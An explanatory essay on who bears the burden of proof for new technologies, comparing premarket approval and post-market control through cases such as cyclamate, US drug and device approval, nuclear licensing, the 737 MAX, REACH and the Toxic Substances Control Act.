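# Who Bears the Burden of Proof for New Technologies: Showing Safety or Showing Harm

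## What is a burden of proof, and what does it decide for a new technology?

A burden of proof is a rule that decides which side loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question. The term comes from the courts, but any system for regulating technology needs such a rule, written or not. Some products, such as medicines, can't be sold until their developer shows that they are safe enough. Others can stay on sale until a regulator or an injured person shows that they cause harm. The choice between these arrangements matters most when the evidence is unclear, as it often is for new technologies, because few people have used them yet and some harms take years to appear. Governments have faced this choice over food additives, drugs and industrial chemicals, and they now face it over advanced AI.

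### The cyclamate decision

The artificial sweetener cyclamate illustrates the rule. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1951 on an application from Abbott Laboratories, and it became a common ingredient in diet foods. In a two-year study that Abbott commissioned in 1967, eight of the 60 rats fed a mixture of ten parts cyclamate to one part saccharin developed bladder tumours. The FDA ended general food use in 1969 and the remaining sales under drug labels in 1970. Abbott petitioned in 1973 to bring cyclamate back as a food additive. After a hearing, a reopened hearing and dozens of studies, the FDA commissioner issued a final refusal in *Cyclamate (Cyclamic Acid, Calcium Cyclamate, and Sodium Cyclamate), Commissioner's Decision* (1980).

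The first ground for refusal was that cyclamate "has not been shown not to cause cancer", and the second was that it had not been shown not to cause heritable genetic damage. US law also had a stricter provision, the Delaney clause, which banned any additive found to induce cancer in people or animals. The Commissioner did not apply that clause because the evidence did not conclusively establish that cyclamate was a carcinogen. The evidence therefore proved neither harm nor its absence, and Abbott lost because the statute required it to establish safety "to a reasonable certainty".

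The Commissioner classed several studies as suggestive of a cancer risk, and the judge who ran the hearings thought the reopened evidence had made one more likely. Still, the same evidence might well have left cyclamate on the market under the pre-1958 law in force when it first went on sale, which required the FDA to show that an additive posed a hazard before prohibiting its sale. Abbott's task of proving safety was possible in principle. Ten months after the cyclamate decision, FDA's *Aspartame* (1981) applied the same law as that decision and found that a rival sweetener "has been shown to be safe".

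### Two burdens, a standard and a default

Lawyers use "burden of proof" for two different duties. The burden of production is the duty to present evidence. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker, and whoever carries it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. The US Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) distinguishes the two, and the history of the case shows how the burden of persuasion can decide a dispute. The parents of a disabled boy in Maryland wanted their school district to pay his private-school fees. An administrative law judge (an official who hears disputes with public bodies) found the evidence close, held that the parents had to persuade him, and ruled for the district. A federal court then moved the burden to the district. The same judge reconsidered the case, found the evidence in "equipoise" (evenly balanced), and ruled for the parents. The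 Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief.

The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be to meet the burden. Civil courts usually require a claim to be more probable than not, while criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The default is what the law allows before anyone has proved safety or harm.

In the same case, the Supreme Court remarked that very few disputes end in a true tie. The burden of persuasion settles only near-ties when the test is "more probable than not", but it decides more cases as the standard of proof rises. If a developer must show safety to a reasonable certainty, it loses every case that falls short of that standard, including cases in which the product is probably safe. Under the US drug law provision at issue in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration*, for example, the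 agency must refuse a drug if it has "insufficient information" to determine whether the drug is safe.

A legislature can also shift the burden of proof without mentioning it. By default in US administrative proceedings, whoever proposes a rule or order has the burden of persuasion. The US Supreme Court's *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) applied that default to strike down a practice of awarding benefits to injured workers whenever the evidence was evenly balanced. The developer is the one seeking an order when a product needs a licence, whereas the agency is when it wants to ban a product that is already lawful. Adding or removing a licence requirement therefore changes who loses a close case, unless a statute provides otherwise.

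Unlike the burden of persuasion, the burden of production can shift from one party to the other. Once a party has put in enough evidence to win if nobody answers, the other side has to answer. A regulator cannot simply refuse to believe an applicant's credible test results. In the 1994 case, the US Supreme Court quoted congressional committee reports stating that no agency may "stand mute" in the face of such evidence.

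### Five questions inside one rule

"Who has the burden of proof?" therefore combines at least five questions about a technology rule, and a legislature can answer each separately. The table compares the cyclamate refusal with a dispute over 23 colour additives that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in *McIlwain v. Hayes* (1982).

| Question | Cyclamate, 1973–1980 | Colour additives, 1960–1982 |
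|---|---|---|
| Who must produce evidence? | The manufacturer | The manufacturers |
| Who must persuade? | The manufacturer | The manufacturers |
| How strongly? | To a reasonable certainty | To the FDA Commissioner's satisfaction, on the best tests available |
| What is allowed meanwhile? | No sale | Sale continues |
| Who decides? | The FDA Commissioner, after a hearing | The FDA Commissioner, with court review |

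The fourth row accounts for most of the practical difference. In 1960 Congress required industry to prove colour additives safe, but it let colours already in use stay on a provisional list during testing, initially for two and a half years. The FDA kept extending the deadline. More than twenty years later, 23 colours were still on sale without having been proved safe, and a consumer group sued. The court sided with the agency. Test methods had improved so fast that each round of studies, once completed, no longer met the latest requirements, and no data so far pointed to harm. Industry carried the burden of persuasion throughout, but for two decades it only had to pay for testing and lost no sales as a result.

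On the third question, Judge Bork wrote in substance in the court's opinion that nobody proves safety outright. A manufacturer runs the best available tests, and if they find no harm, the regulator treats the additive as safe. This standard rises as the tests improve.

The fifth question decided what happened to saccharin. The FDA proposed restricting the sweetener in 1977 because it caused cancer in animals. *The Regulation of Artificial Sweeteners* (Cummings, 1984) recounts how Congress delayed the restrictions after a public outcry and pressure from industry.

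The answers can also change over a product's life. Titanium dioxide, a white pigment, had long been a permitted food colour in Europe when the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reassessed it in 2021. The evidence for general toxic effects was inconclusive, but EFSA could not rule out damage to DNA, and its *Titanium dioxide* concludes that the pigment is no longer safe as a food additive. Because of that doubt, the European Commission removed the permission in *Commission Regulation (EU) 2022/63* (2022), while noting that EFSA had identified no immediate health concern. In the United States, the FDA's *Titanium Dioxide as a Color Additive in Foods* still lists the pigment as allowed at up to 1% of a food's weight, while the agency reviews a 2023 petition against it.

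The EU and the US both require approval before sale, so that requirement cannot explain the split. Part of the split is a disagreement about evidence. The FDA objects that some of the DNA tests used material unlike the food colour, and it found no such concern itself. But the two systems also seem to treat approved products differently. The EU required a fresh risk assessment of every additive permitted before 2009, and unresolved doubt counted against the product. FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Nudge to Phase Out Petroleum-Derived Color Additives* notes that rescinding an existing US approval for a synthetic food dye would take evidence that the dye is unsafe, which would mean that the burden shifts from showing safety to showing harm once the dye is approved.

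### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can mistakenly allow a technology that does more harm than good (a false approval), or block or delay one that does more good than harm (a false refusal). When the evidence is inconclusive, the only possible mistake is a false refusal if the default is "no" and a false approval if the default is "yes."

The Commission weighed doubt about safety against the harm of a false refusal when it regulated titanium dioxide. It removed the pigment from food but left it in medicines for the time being, because the European Medicines Agency had warned that a forced replacement would almost certainly cause significant shortages. The doubt about whether the pigment damages DNA was the same in both uses, but a false refusal would have done much more harm in medicines.

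Two kinds of rule put these defaults into practice. Premarket approval forbids sale or use until an authority permits it, while post-market control allows sale or use until an authority or a court restricts it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) describes premarket approval as treating products as dangerous "unless and until" businesses do the scientific work to demonstrate safety. Without it, the Commission added, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. Premarket approval usually comes with a burden of persuasion on the developer, but a developer can also carry that burden while the product is already on sale, as with the colour additives.

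### What 100 harm-free uses prove

Suppose a device's only danger is that any single use may injure somebody, and the law sets the acceptable risk at 1 in 1,000 per use. People have used the device 100 times and nobody has been hurt.

If the true chance of injury per use is *p*, the chance of *n* harm-free uses in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which so clean a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

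(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* · ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, the surgeons Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged their peers to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero, and they gave it for *n* above 30. For 100 harm-free uses, the bound is about 3%, so the record is compatible with a device that injures nobody or one that injures almost three users in every hundred. The developer needs about 3,000 harm-free uses to lower the bound to 1 in 1,000.

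If the regulator instead had to show, at the same level of strictness, that the risk is above 1 in 1,000, one injury in 100 uses would not be enough. A device exactly at the limit would produce at least one injury in about 10% of such runs. Two injuries would be enough, because a device at the limit would produce two or more less than 0.5% of the time.

| Record so far | Developer must show risk below 1 in 1,000 | Regulator must show risk above 1 in 1,000 |
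|---|---|---|
| No injuries in 100 uses | Forbidden | Permitted |
| One injury in 100 uses | Forbidden | Permitted |
| Two injuries in 100 uses | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| No injuries in 3,000 uses | Permitted | Permitted |

The burden decides the outcome only in the first two rows, and a new technology starts in the first. Each rule has its own typical failure there. A device with a true risk of 1 in 100, ten times the limit, has a 37% chance of getting through its first 100 uses without an injury, in which case it stays on sale under the regulator's burden. Under the developer's burden, a device with a true risk of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the limit, has a 26% chance of losing its clean record by injuring somebody during the 3,000 uses.

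The arithmetic assumes that uses are independent and alike, and that injuries appear immediately. A cancer that takes years to develop would be missing from the early count. The arithmetic also ignores everything else known about the device. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that background knowledge is especially valuable when nothing has gone wrong yet, and that a deliberately cautious 95% bound can backfire when someone uses it in a later decision. A device that closely resembles a proven one does deserve more confidence than 100 injury-free uses alone would justify. But somebody still has to convince the decision-maker that the resemblance holds, so the question of who bears the burden of proof remains.

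The burden of proof affects how much evidence ever exists, as well as how officials read it. Under premarket approval, the developer has to arrange and pay for 3,000 uses as tests. Under post-market control, customers supply those uses, and somebody has to count the injuries. Stephenson, in *Information Acquisition and Institutional Design*, argues that legal scholars have tended to neglect this effect on information gathering, at least where the gatherers are government officials.

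### From "innocent until proved guilty"

*The Burden of Proof*, an article from Chemical and Engineering News held by Harvard's Belfer Center, reports that society had long accepted a new technology if it survived in the marketplace and nobody had convincingly demonstrated harm. Technology was "innocent until proved guilty". The article reports that the burden was shifting to the innovator, that standards of proof kept rising, and that makers of older products such as cars, pesticides and detergents were having to prove their case as well.

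American food law made the change in two steps, for food additives in 1958 and for colour additives in 1960, partly for practical reasons. While the FDA had to do the testing, its small budget limited how quickly it could work, and Congress expected the testing of colours to take a long time. Judge Mikva, who dissented in the colour additives case, wrote that the old allocation had turned the law largely into a dead letter. Long use without visible trouble also lost some of its weight as evidence. By 1980 the GAO, which audits for Congress, reported that several government and private bodies no longer considered a good track record sufficient. They treated it as a starting point that could not establish that a substance was safe to eat over a lifetime.

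The shift has been far from complete. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, EU consumers and their associations must still show in most cases that a product on the market is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. In 2000, the European Commission accepted that authorities might sometimes place the burden on a producer, manufacturer or importer as a specific precaution, but it rejected making this a general rule.

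## How do rules that make the developer show safety work?

US drug approval is the best-known rule of this kind, and Congress built it in stages. In 1938 it required developers to show that their drugs were safe. In 1962 it also required them to show that the drugs worked, and it changed what happens if the regulator does nothing. Similar rules cover devices, reactors, aircraft and chemicals, but they differ a good deal in what the developer has to show and how closely anyone checks.

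### How the default for medicines changed

The first federal drug law, in 1906, required no evidence before sale. *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years* (Meadows, 2006) recounts that the government had to show that a drug's label was false and misleading before it could remove the drug from the market. After 1912 the government could also act against false claims of a cure, but only by proving that the seller intended to defraud. When a former shirt salesman promoted an extract of horsetail weed as a diabetes medicine, the government took him to court and produced the death certificates of diabetics who had taken it, but the jury found for him.

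In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide that contained a poisonous relative of antifreeze. The mixture killed 107 people, many of them children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 then required manufacturers to show that a new drug was safe before marketing it. But an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected within a set period, which Clarke's *50 Years Ago* gives as 60 days. The developer had the burden of persuasion but benefited if the agency was slow. FDA's *Part III* counts 13,000 applications by 1962, or about two every working day.

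The FDA reviewed the sedative thalidomide under this rule after Canada and 20 European and African countries had approved it. Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA medical officer, found the company's data incomplete and refused to approve the drug despite mounting pressure. In 1961 reports began to link thalidomide to severe birth defects, which affected thousands of children in Europe. The 1938 rule had kept the drug off general sale in the United States, but only because Kelsey kept objecting. The rule also left a gap before approval, when, according to Clarke, companies routinely sent new drugs to doctors to try on patients.

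The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 ended automatic approval. The FDA now had 180 days to evaluate an application, and the drug stayed off the market until the agency approved it. The amendments also required "substantial evidence" that the drug was effective. That requirement had little to do with the thalidomide scandal, which was about safety. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings on drug prices and poor evidence for years, and the scandal gave his bill the support it had lacked. Congress also applied the effectiveness test to old products. FDA's *For Consumers* lists among the changes a review of drugs that the agency had approved for safety alone between 1938 and 1962.

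### From the first human test to the pharmacy

A developer who wants to test a drug on people must first send the FDA animal results, manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. Under the current statute, reproduced in GovInfo's *Title 21—Food and Drugs*, the trial may start 30 days later unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold", for example because the drug poses an unreasonable risk to participants. Trials can therefore still start without the FDA's explicit approval, but they put only a small number of people at risk, and participants must normally give informed consent. In June 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on a pilot programme that would shorten this step by letting developers prepare their submissions with qualified research institutions.

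Trials then usually go through three phases. The figures come from FDA's *Step 3*.

| Phase | Participants | Length | Main purpose | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | Several months | Find a tolerable dose and the immediate side effects | About 70% |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | Look for signs of benefit and more side effects | About 33% |
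| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | Test whether the drug benefits patients | About 25–30% |

Multiplying the shares of drugs that pass each phase shows that about 6 or 7 of every 100 drugs that enter human testing get past phase 3. Phase 3 also supplies most of the safety data, but its trials are too small to rule out rare side effects. If none of 3,000 people has a particular side effect, the rule of three implies that its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, which could mean thousands of people harmed once millions use the drug.

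The developer next files an application with reports of all its studies, favourable or not. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. The review takes six to ten months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists and other specialists each examine their own part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The agency may consult outside experts, but a senior FDA official makes the decision.

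The agency must refuse a drug if the tests "do not show that such drug is safe", so inconclusive tests count against the developer. The agency must approve the drug if none of the statute's grounds for refusal applies. In practice, a developer whose application falls short receives a letter listing the deficiencies and can then supply more evidence, ask for a hearing or withdraw.

Approval shifts only part of the burden of proof to the FDA. An approved drug stays on sale until the agency acts, and the agency must normally give notice and offer a hearing before it withdraws approval. But it does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. It can withdraw approval if new evidence, taken together with the old, leaves the drug "not shown to be safe". In an emergency, the health secretary can suspend approval at once. Companies must report side effects, and doctors and patients can report them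 voluntarily. Most newly discovered risks lead to a warning on the label, and withdrawals are rare.

### "Safe" does not mean free of risk

Every drug has side effects, so requiring zero risk would ban all of them. The FDA considers a drug safe when its benefits appear to outweigh its known risks. A cancer drug that damages the heart may pass this test, but a cold remedy that did the same would not. The agency's latest draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), adds that a riskier drug may need both a larger benefit and stronger evidence of it.

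A drug with no benefit cannot justify any risk, so evidence of effectiveness is also part of the safety case. The FDA accepts more uncertainty when refusing a drug would do patients more harm. Under accelerated approval, formalised in 1992, it can approve a drug for a serious illness that has no satisfactory treatment based on an effect that is likely to predict benefit, such as a shrinking tumour. The company must then confirm that patients do better, and the FDA can withdraw the drug if they don't.

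### One trial or two?

For decades the FDA usually expected two convincing trials before approving a drug. Since 1997 the law has allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results from a related disease, and the agency has increasingly used that option. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) found that approvals since 2017 had most often relied on one study. In September 2025 the FDA announced its Rare Disease Evidence Principles, which offered a one-trial route for some genetic diseases with very few patients. *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) then announced that one trial plus confirmatory evidence would be the default for new drugs generally. Makary was then the FDA commissioner, and Prasad ran its centre for vaccines and other biological products.

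They concede that two trials protect better against luck. At the usual threshold, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking effective in one trial, or 250 in 10,000. The chance that it looks effective in both of two trials is 0.025 × 0.025, or about 6 in 10,000. But they argue that this protection matters most when companies test substances that they have little reason to expect will work, and that developers now usually understand a drug's mechanism before the final trial. They also argue that a badly designed trial will mislead no matter how many times a company repeats it.

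How much the second trial adds depends on how many of the drugs tested really work. Suppose 1,000 drugs enter final testing, each trial detects a useful drug 90% of the time, and approval depends on the trials alone:

| | One trial required | Two trials required |
|---|---|---|
| If 300 of the 1,000 work | 270 useful and about 18 useless drugs pass | 243 useful drugs and fewer than 1 useless drug pass |
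| If 50 of the 1,000 work | 45 useful and about 24 useless drugs pass | About 41 useful drugs and fewer than 1 useless drug pass |

With one trial, useless drugs make up about 6% of approvals in the first case and 35% in the second. A second trial blocks most of these useless drugs but also some useful ones, and in the first case it blocks more useful drugs than useless ones. The argument from better biology is therefore sound within limits. But by the FDA's own figures, most drugs that enter phase 3 don't get past it, even though developers chose them based on earlier results. A single trial also usually includes fewer patients, so it is less likely to detect a rare side effect.

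The June 2026 draft guidance is more cautious than the announcement. Usually, either the single trial must be "highly persuasive" or the confirmatory evidence must be strong, ideally from well-controlled trials of a related disease or drug. The draft warns that the usual 2.5% threshold may be too lax when there was little prior reason to expect the drug to work, and FDA divisions may still recommend a second trial. Lawyers and specialists disagree about how much has changed. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) treats one trial plus confirmatory evidence as the new default, while AMR.Solutions' *FDA substantial effectiveness guidance and EMA evaluation of antifungal agents concept paper* (2026) treats the draft as clarifying a principle that dates from the 1990s. The dispute is about the standard of proof, since the burden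 of persuasion has stayed with the developer throughout.

### Four other regimes on the same five questions

| Regime | Who must produce evidence? | Who must persuade? | How strongly? | What is allowed meanwhile? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US drugs | Developer | Developer | Benefits outweigh risks, with substantial evidence of effectiveness | Trials | FDA |
| US devices, full approval | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness | Trials | FDA |
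| US devices, clearance | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Substantial equivalence to a device already lawfully sold | No general sale | FDA |
| US nuclear reactors | Applicant, though opponents must support their objections | Applicant | Reasonable assurance of adequate protection | No operation | Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
| US airliners | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Compliance with detailed standards and no unsafe feature | Test flights | Federal Aviation Administration, partly through the manufacturer's staff |
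| EU chemicals, registration | Manufacturer or importer | Nobody, beyond a check for completeness | A complete file | No sale at one tonne a year or more | European Chemicals Agency |
| EU chemicals, authorisation | Company that wants to use a listed substance | The same company | Adequate control of the risk, or benefits that outweigh it and no suitable alternative | Use until a cut-off date, or longer if the company applied in time | European Commission |

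### Medical devices: proof by resemblance

Congress extended premarket review to medical devices in 1976 but gave most of them an easier route than drugs. The riskiest devices, such as replacement heart valves, need full approval, usually with clinical trials. Most others that need review go through "510(k) clearance", named after a section of the statute. The manufacturer has to show that its device is as safe and effective as an older one with the same intended use, and that any difference in technology raises no new kinds of safety question. The FDA may have cleared that older device in the same way, and the chain of comparisons can go back to products on sale before 1976, whose makers never had to prove them safe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the US Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent 1,200 hours on an average full review, compared with 20 hours on a clearance.

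Studies of recalls are mixed on this shortcut. *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that involved a risk of serious injury or death. Eighty were of cleared devices and 21 were of fully approved ones. But far more devices are cleared than fully approved, so these counts are weak evidence of the risk per device. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin and colleagues, 2021) compared rates and found that fully approved devices were more likely to be recalled. Because full review handles the most dangerous devices, this higher rate doesn't show that the review is useless.

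Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, found that devices cleared by resemblance to a product with a serious recall were about six times as likely as other cleared devices to have a serious recall themselves. Resemblance to an earlier device supports a new device's safety only as far as the evidence shows the earlier one was safe, and the new device can inherit the earlier one's flaws.

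### Nuclear reactors: the applicant's burden and a faster clock

Anyone who wants to operate a commercial reactor in the United States needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The applicant must provide "reasonable assurance" that the plant will not endanger public health and safety. Members of the public can challenge an application at a hearing, but they must first offer some support for their objection. The applicant then has to persuade the hearing board. In 1976 the D.C. Circuit rejected the argument that reasonable assurance means proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The NRC also accepts some risk. Under its 1986 safety goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of sudden death that neighbours already face from other accidents.

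When the developer must show safety, a regulator can refuse an application because information is missing. In January 2022, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission denied Oklo's application for a small reactor in Idaho because it had significant gaps in its information about possible accidents and about which components mattered for safety. The commission did not find that the reactor was dangerous, and Oklo was free to apply again.

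After licensing, part of the burden moves to the regulator. Under its "backfit" rule, the NRC must show that a change going beyond what adequate protection requires would substantially increase safety and justify its cost.

Recent reforms have focused on speed. The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 cut fees for developers of advanced reactors, set a 25-month limit for some applications at existing nuclear sites, and required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. An executive order of May 2025 went further, directing the NRC to write rules with an 18-month limit for decisions on new reactors and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk.

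Neither reform formally moves the burden of persuasion. Under the executive order, a late review caps the fees that the NRC can collect, whereas under the 1938 drug law it allowed the product onto the market. Still, a regulator with less time may ask fewer questions, and assuming that radiation does less harm would make the same reactor easier to approve. The order also directs the NRC not to re-examine risks that the energy or defence department already addressed when testing a design, which gives part of the decision to agencies with an interest in building reactors.

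### Aircraft: when the applicant helps to check its own proof

An aircraft manufacturer has to show the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that a new design meets detailed safety standards. For an airliner, any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which FAA guidance interprets as about one in a billion flight hours. No manufacturer could fly enough hours to show this. The rule of three would require three billion hours without such a failure, which would take a fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, 1,000 years. Manufacturers instead calculate the risk from component failure rates, the number of backups and assumptions about how pilots will react, so the result can be wrong if any of these inputs is wrong.

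Checking a manufacturer's evidence of safety takes expertise that is often concentrated at the manufacturer. US law therefore lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate much of the work to company employees, who examine designs on its behalf while the company pays their salaries. This means a company that must show the FAA its design is safe also does part of the agency's review.

Boeing's 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in 2017, exposed the weakness of this arrangement. Its new software, MCAS, could push the nose down automatically based on a single sensor's reading, and Boeing made the software much more powerful during development. Faulty readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, and the two crashes killed 346 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond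 quickly and correctly, without testing how they would cope with the many simultaneous alarms a failed sensor could set off. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had not adequately understood MCAS, partly because Boeing's documents did not present it as one complete system. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software.

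Boeing had the burden of proof throughout, but that was not enough. The regulator also needed the information and independence to tell whether Boeing had met that burden.

The default after approval also mattered, because the MAX could keep flying until the FAA found a basis for grounding it. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer as many as 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It sent pilots instructions and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Two days after the second crash, the FAA still said it had no basis for grounding the MAX, although China and the EU had already done so. It grounded the aircraft a day later. A 2020 law then required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems and limited what the FAA could delegate. The FAA also took back the final safety check on each new MAX,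 but since September 2025 it has again let Boeing do some of those checks.

### Chemicals in the EU: "no data, no market"

The EU's chemicals regulation, REACH, took effect in 2007. It requires any company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year to register it with data on its hazards. The regulation's name for this rule is "no data, no market". The required tests increase with tonnage, and from ten tonnes a year the company must also assess how to use the substance safely. Chemicals already on the market had staggered registration deadlines up to 2018.

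Registration puts the burden of production on industry but hardly any burden of persuasion. The European Chemicals Agency checks whether a file is complete, and the company may go ahead after three weeks if it hears no objection, much as under the 1938 drug law. The agency examines data quality only later and only for some files. It originally had to check at least 5% of them, and the EU raised that minimum to 20% in 2020. A substance can therefore be on sale for years before anyone outside the company looks closely at the evidence.

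The rules are much stricter for substances the EU lists as being of very high concern, for instance because they cause cancer. After a cut-off date, a company may use one only with an authorisation, and the company must show that it qualifies. In 2019 the EU's General Court annulled an authorisation for two lead-based pigments because the European Commission had not properly established that there were no suitable alternatives. The court held that if uncertainty about alternatives remains, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse the authorisation. The EU's highest court upheld the annulment in 2021.

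To restrict a substance outside that list, an authority has to show an unacceptable risk. REACH thus makes companies supply data on almost every chemical in substantial use, but makes them prove acceptable use for only a small number. For the rest, the burden of proof is still on the regulator, as it long was under US chemicals law.

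## How do rules that make the regulator show harm work?

When the regulator must show harm, a company may sell a product until the regulator shows that it is harmful. The leading US example is the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, which covers industrial chemicals, as REACH does in the EU. The Act's designers wanted to prevent harm. *Three Years After* (McLean, 2020) traces the Act to a 1971 White House council report that objected to letting the whole population "be used as a laboratory". But the Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict a chemical only after showing that it posed an "unreasonable risk", and for forty years the agency rarely did so.

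### Why the EPA lacked the data to demand data

The Act treated chemicals already in use differently from new ones. The EPA published a list of existing chemicals in 1979, and companies could keep selling the roughly 62,000 substances on sale by then without review. A company that wanted to make an unlisted chemical had to notify the EPA 90 days ahead. If the agency did not act in time, production could start, much as under the 1938 drug law.

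The notice had to include any test results the company already had, but the company did not have to run tests. In 2005 the GAO reported that only about 15% of notices contained health or safety test data. When data were missing, EPA staff compared the new chemical with better-known ones of similar structure. Companies had a reason to avoid testing, because the results might give the EPA grounds to restrict a chemical it could otherwise only suspect was harmful.

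The EPA could require tests, but it generally had to make a finding about risk before it could demand information (Yen and Bowers, 2021, *Title I of the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)*). Under the original Act, it had to find either that the chemical "may present" an unreasonable risk, or that companies made it in large quantities and people or the environment were substantially exposed to it. The first finding required some evidence of toxicity and exposure, which was often what the tests would have supplied. The agency also had to issue a formal regulation and be ready to defend it in court. EPA officials told the GAO that such a regulation could take two to ten years. By 2005 the agency had required testing for fewer than 200 of the 62,000 existing chemicals.

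When a drug application lacks data, the FDA refuses it. Under the 1976 Act, missing data usually kept a chemical on the market.

### How the asbestos ban fell

The EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979 and banned most asbestos products in 1989. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit struck down most of the ban. The court accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but its main objection was that the Act required the "least burdensome" regulation that would adequately address the risk, and the EPA had not proved that a ban met that test. McLean explains that the agency had compared no further regulation with a complete end to asbestos manufacturing, without working out the costs and benefits of steps in between, such as warning labels or limits on particular uses.

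The court also rejected the way the EPA weighed costs against benefits. The agency expected the whole ban to save between 148 and 202 lives at a cost of $450–800 million, or roughly $2–5 million per life. But for asbestos pipe, shingles and roof coatings, the court put the cost at $200–300 million to save about seven lives over 13 years, and it did not believe that Congress would have thought this reasonable. The court would not let the EPA justify high costs by citing unquantified lives saved after 2000, which was a serious obstacle because asbestos can take decades to cause disease.

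Finally, the EPA had to weigh the dangers of asbestos substitutes when someone presented credible evidence of them, though it did not have to seek out and test every substitute. The EPA conceded that many substitutes could themselves cause cancer, and the court thought that asbestos-free brakes might lead to more road deaths. The court's reasoning here is somewhat persuasive, because a ban that pushes users towards something worse is a false refusal. But together the requirements meant that the EPA had to prove harm and also show, for each product, that its remedy was better than the milder alternatives.

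The court did uphold the ban on asbestos products that were no longer sold in the US and on future ones. It accepted that nobody could calculate the costs and benefits of products that did not yet exist.

### How many chemicals did the EPA restrict?

Yen and Bowers list eight chemicals or groups of chemicals that the EPA had restricted by 2021, six of them before the 2016 reform. The GAO counted five in 2005 because it included only existing chemicals or groups, and the sixth rule, on metalworking fluids, dealt with new chemicals. The five were chlorofluorocarbons in aerosol cans, dioxin-contaminated waste, hexavalent chromium in some cooling towers, asbestos, and PCBs (a group of industrial oils).

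The count of five overstates what the EPA could prove. Congress had ordered the ban on PCBs in the Act, and the court had struck down most of the asbestos rule. Other environmental laws later replaced the rules on chlorofluorocarbons and dioxin waste. After the 1991 decision, the EPA largely stopped trying to restrict existing chemicals and turned to new ones, where it had more leverage. McLean notes that it did not complete another rule restricting an existing chemical under its main power until 2019.

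These numbers show that the EPA had never closely examined most of the chemicals on the list, and so had not found them safe. That doesn't mean thousands of dangerous chemicals escaped control, because some of the substances are harmless and other laws cover emissions, workplaces and waste.

### What changed in 2016

In 2016 Congress rewrote the Act with support from both parties and much of the chemical industry.

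| | 1976 Act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| New chemical, and the EPA misses its deadline | Production may start | Production may not start |
| New chemical, and the evidence is insufficient | Production may start unless the EPA acts | The EPA must restrict it by order |
| Existing chemical, while the EPA studies it | Sale continues | Sale continues |
| What the EPA must show to restrict an existing chemical | A risk that is unreasonable after weighing costs, and the least burdensome remedy | A risk that is unreasonable regardless of costs, and a remedy that goes as far as necessary to remove it |
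| How the EPA can require tests | By regulation, after a finding on risk or exposure | Also by order, if it explains why it needs the data |

The largest change is that a company can start unrestricted production of a new chemical only after the EPA has found that it is "not likely" to present an unreasonable risk. This is a weaker form of premarket approval than the one for drugs. The company still doesn't have to submit a standard set of tests, and "not likely" is a less demanding standard than a reasonable certainty of safety.

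Restrictions on new chemicals became much more common after the law changed. The GAO reported in 2005 that, under the old law, the EPA had acted to reduce the risks of just over a tenth of the 32,000 new chemicals it had reviewed. Reviews also slowed. The GAO reported in 2023 that the EPA had met the 90-day deadline in fewer than 10% of cases from 2017 to 2022. A slow review used to favour the company, but now it keeps the product off the market, even when the product would replace something more dangerous.

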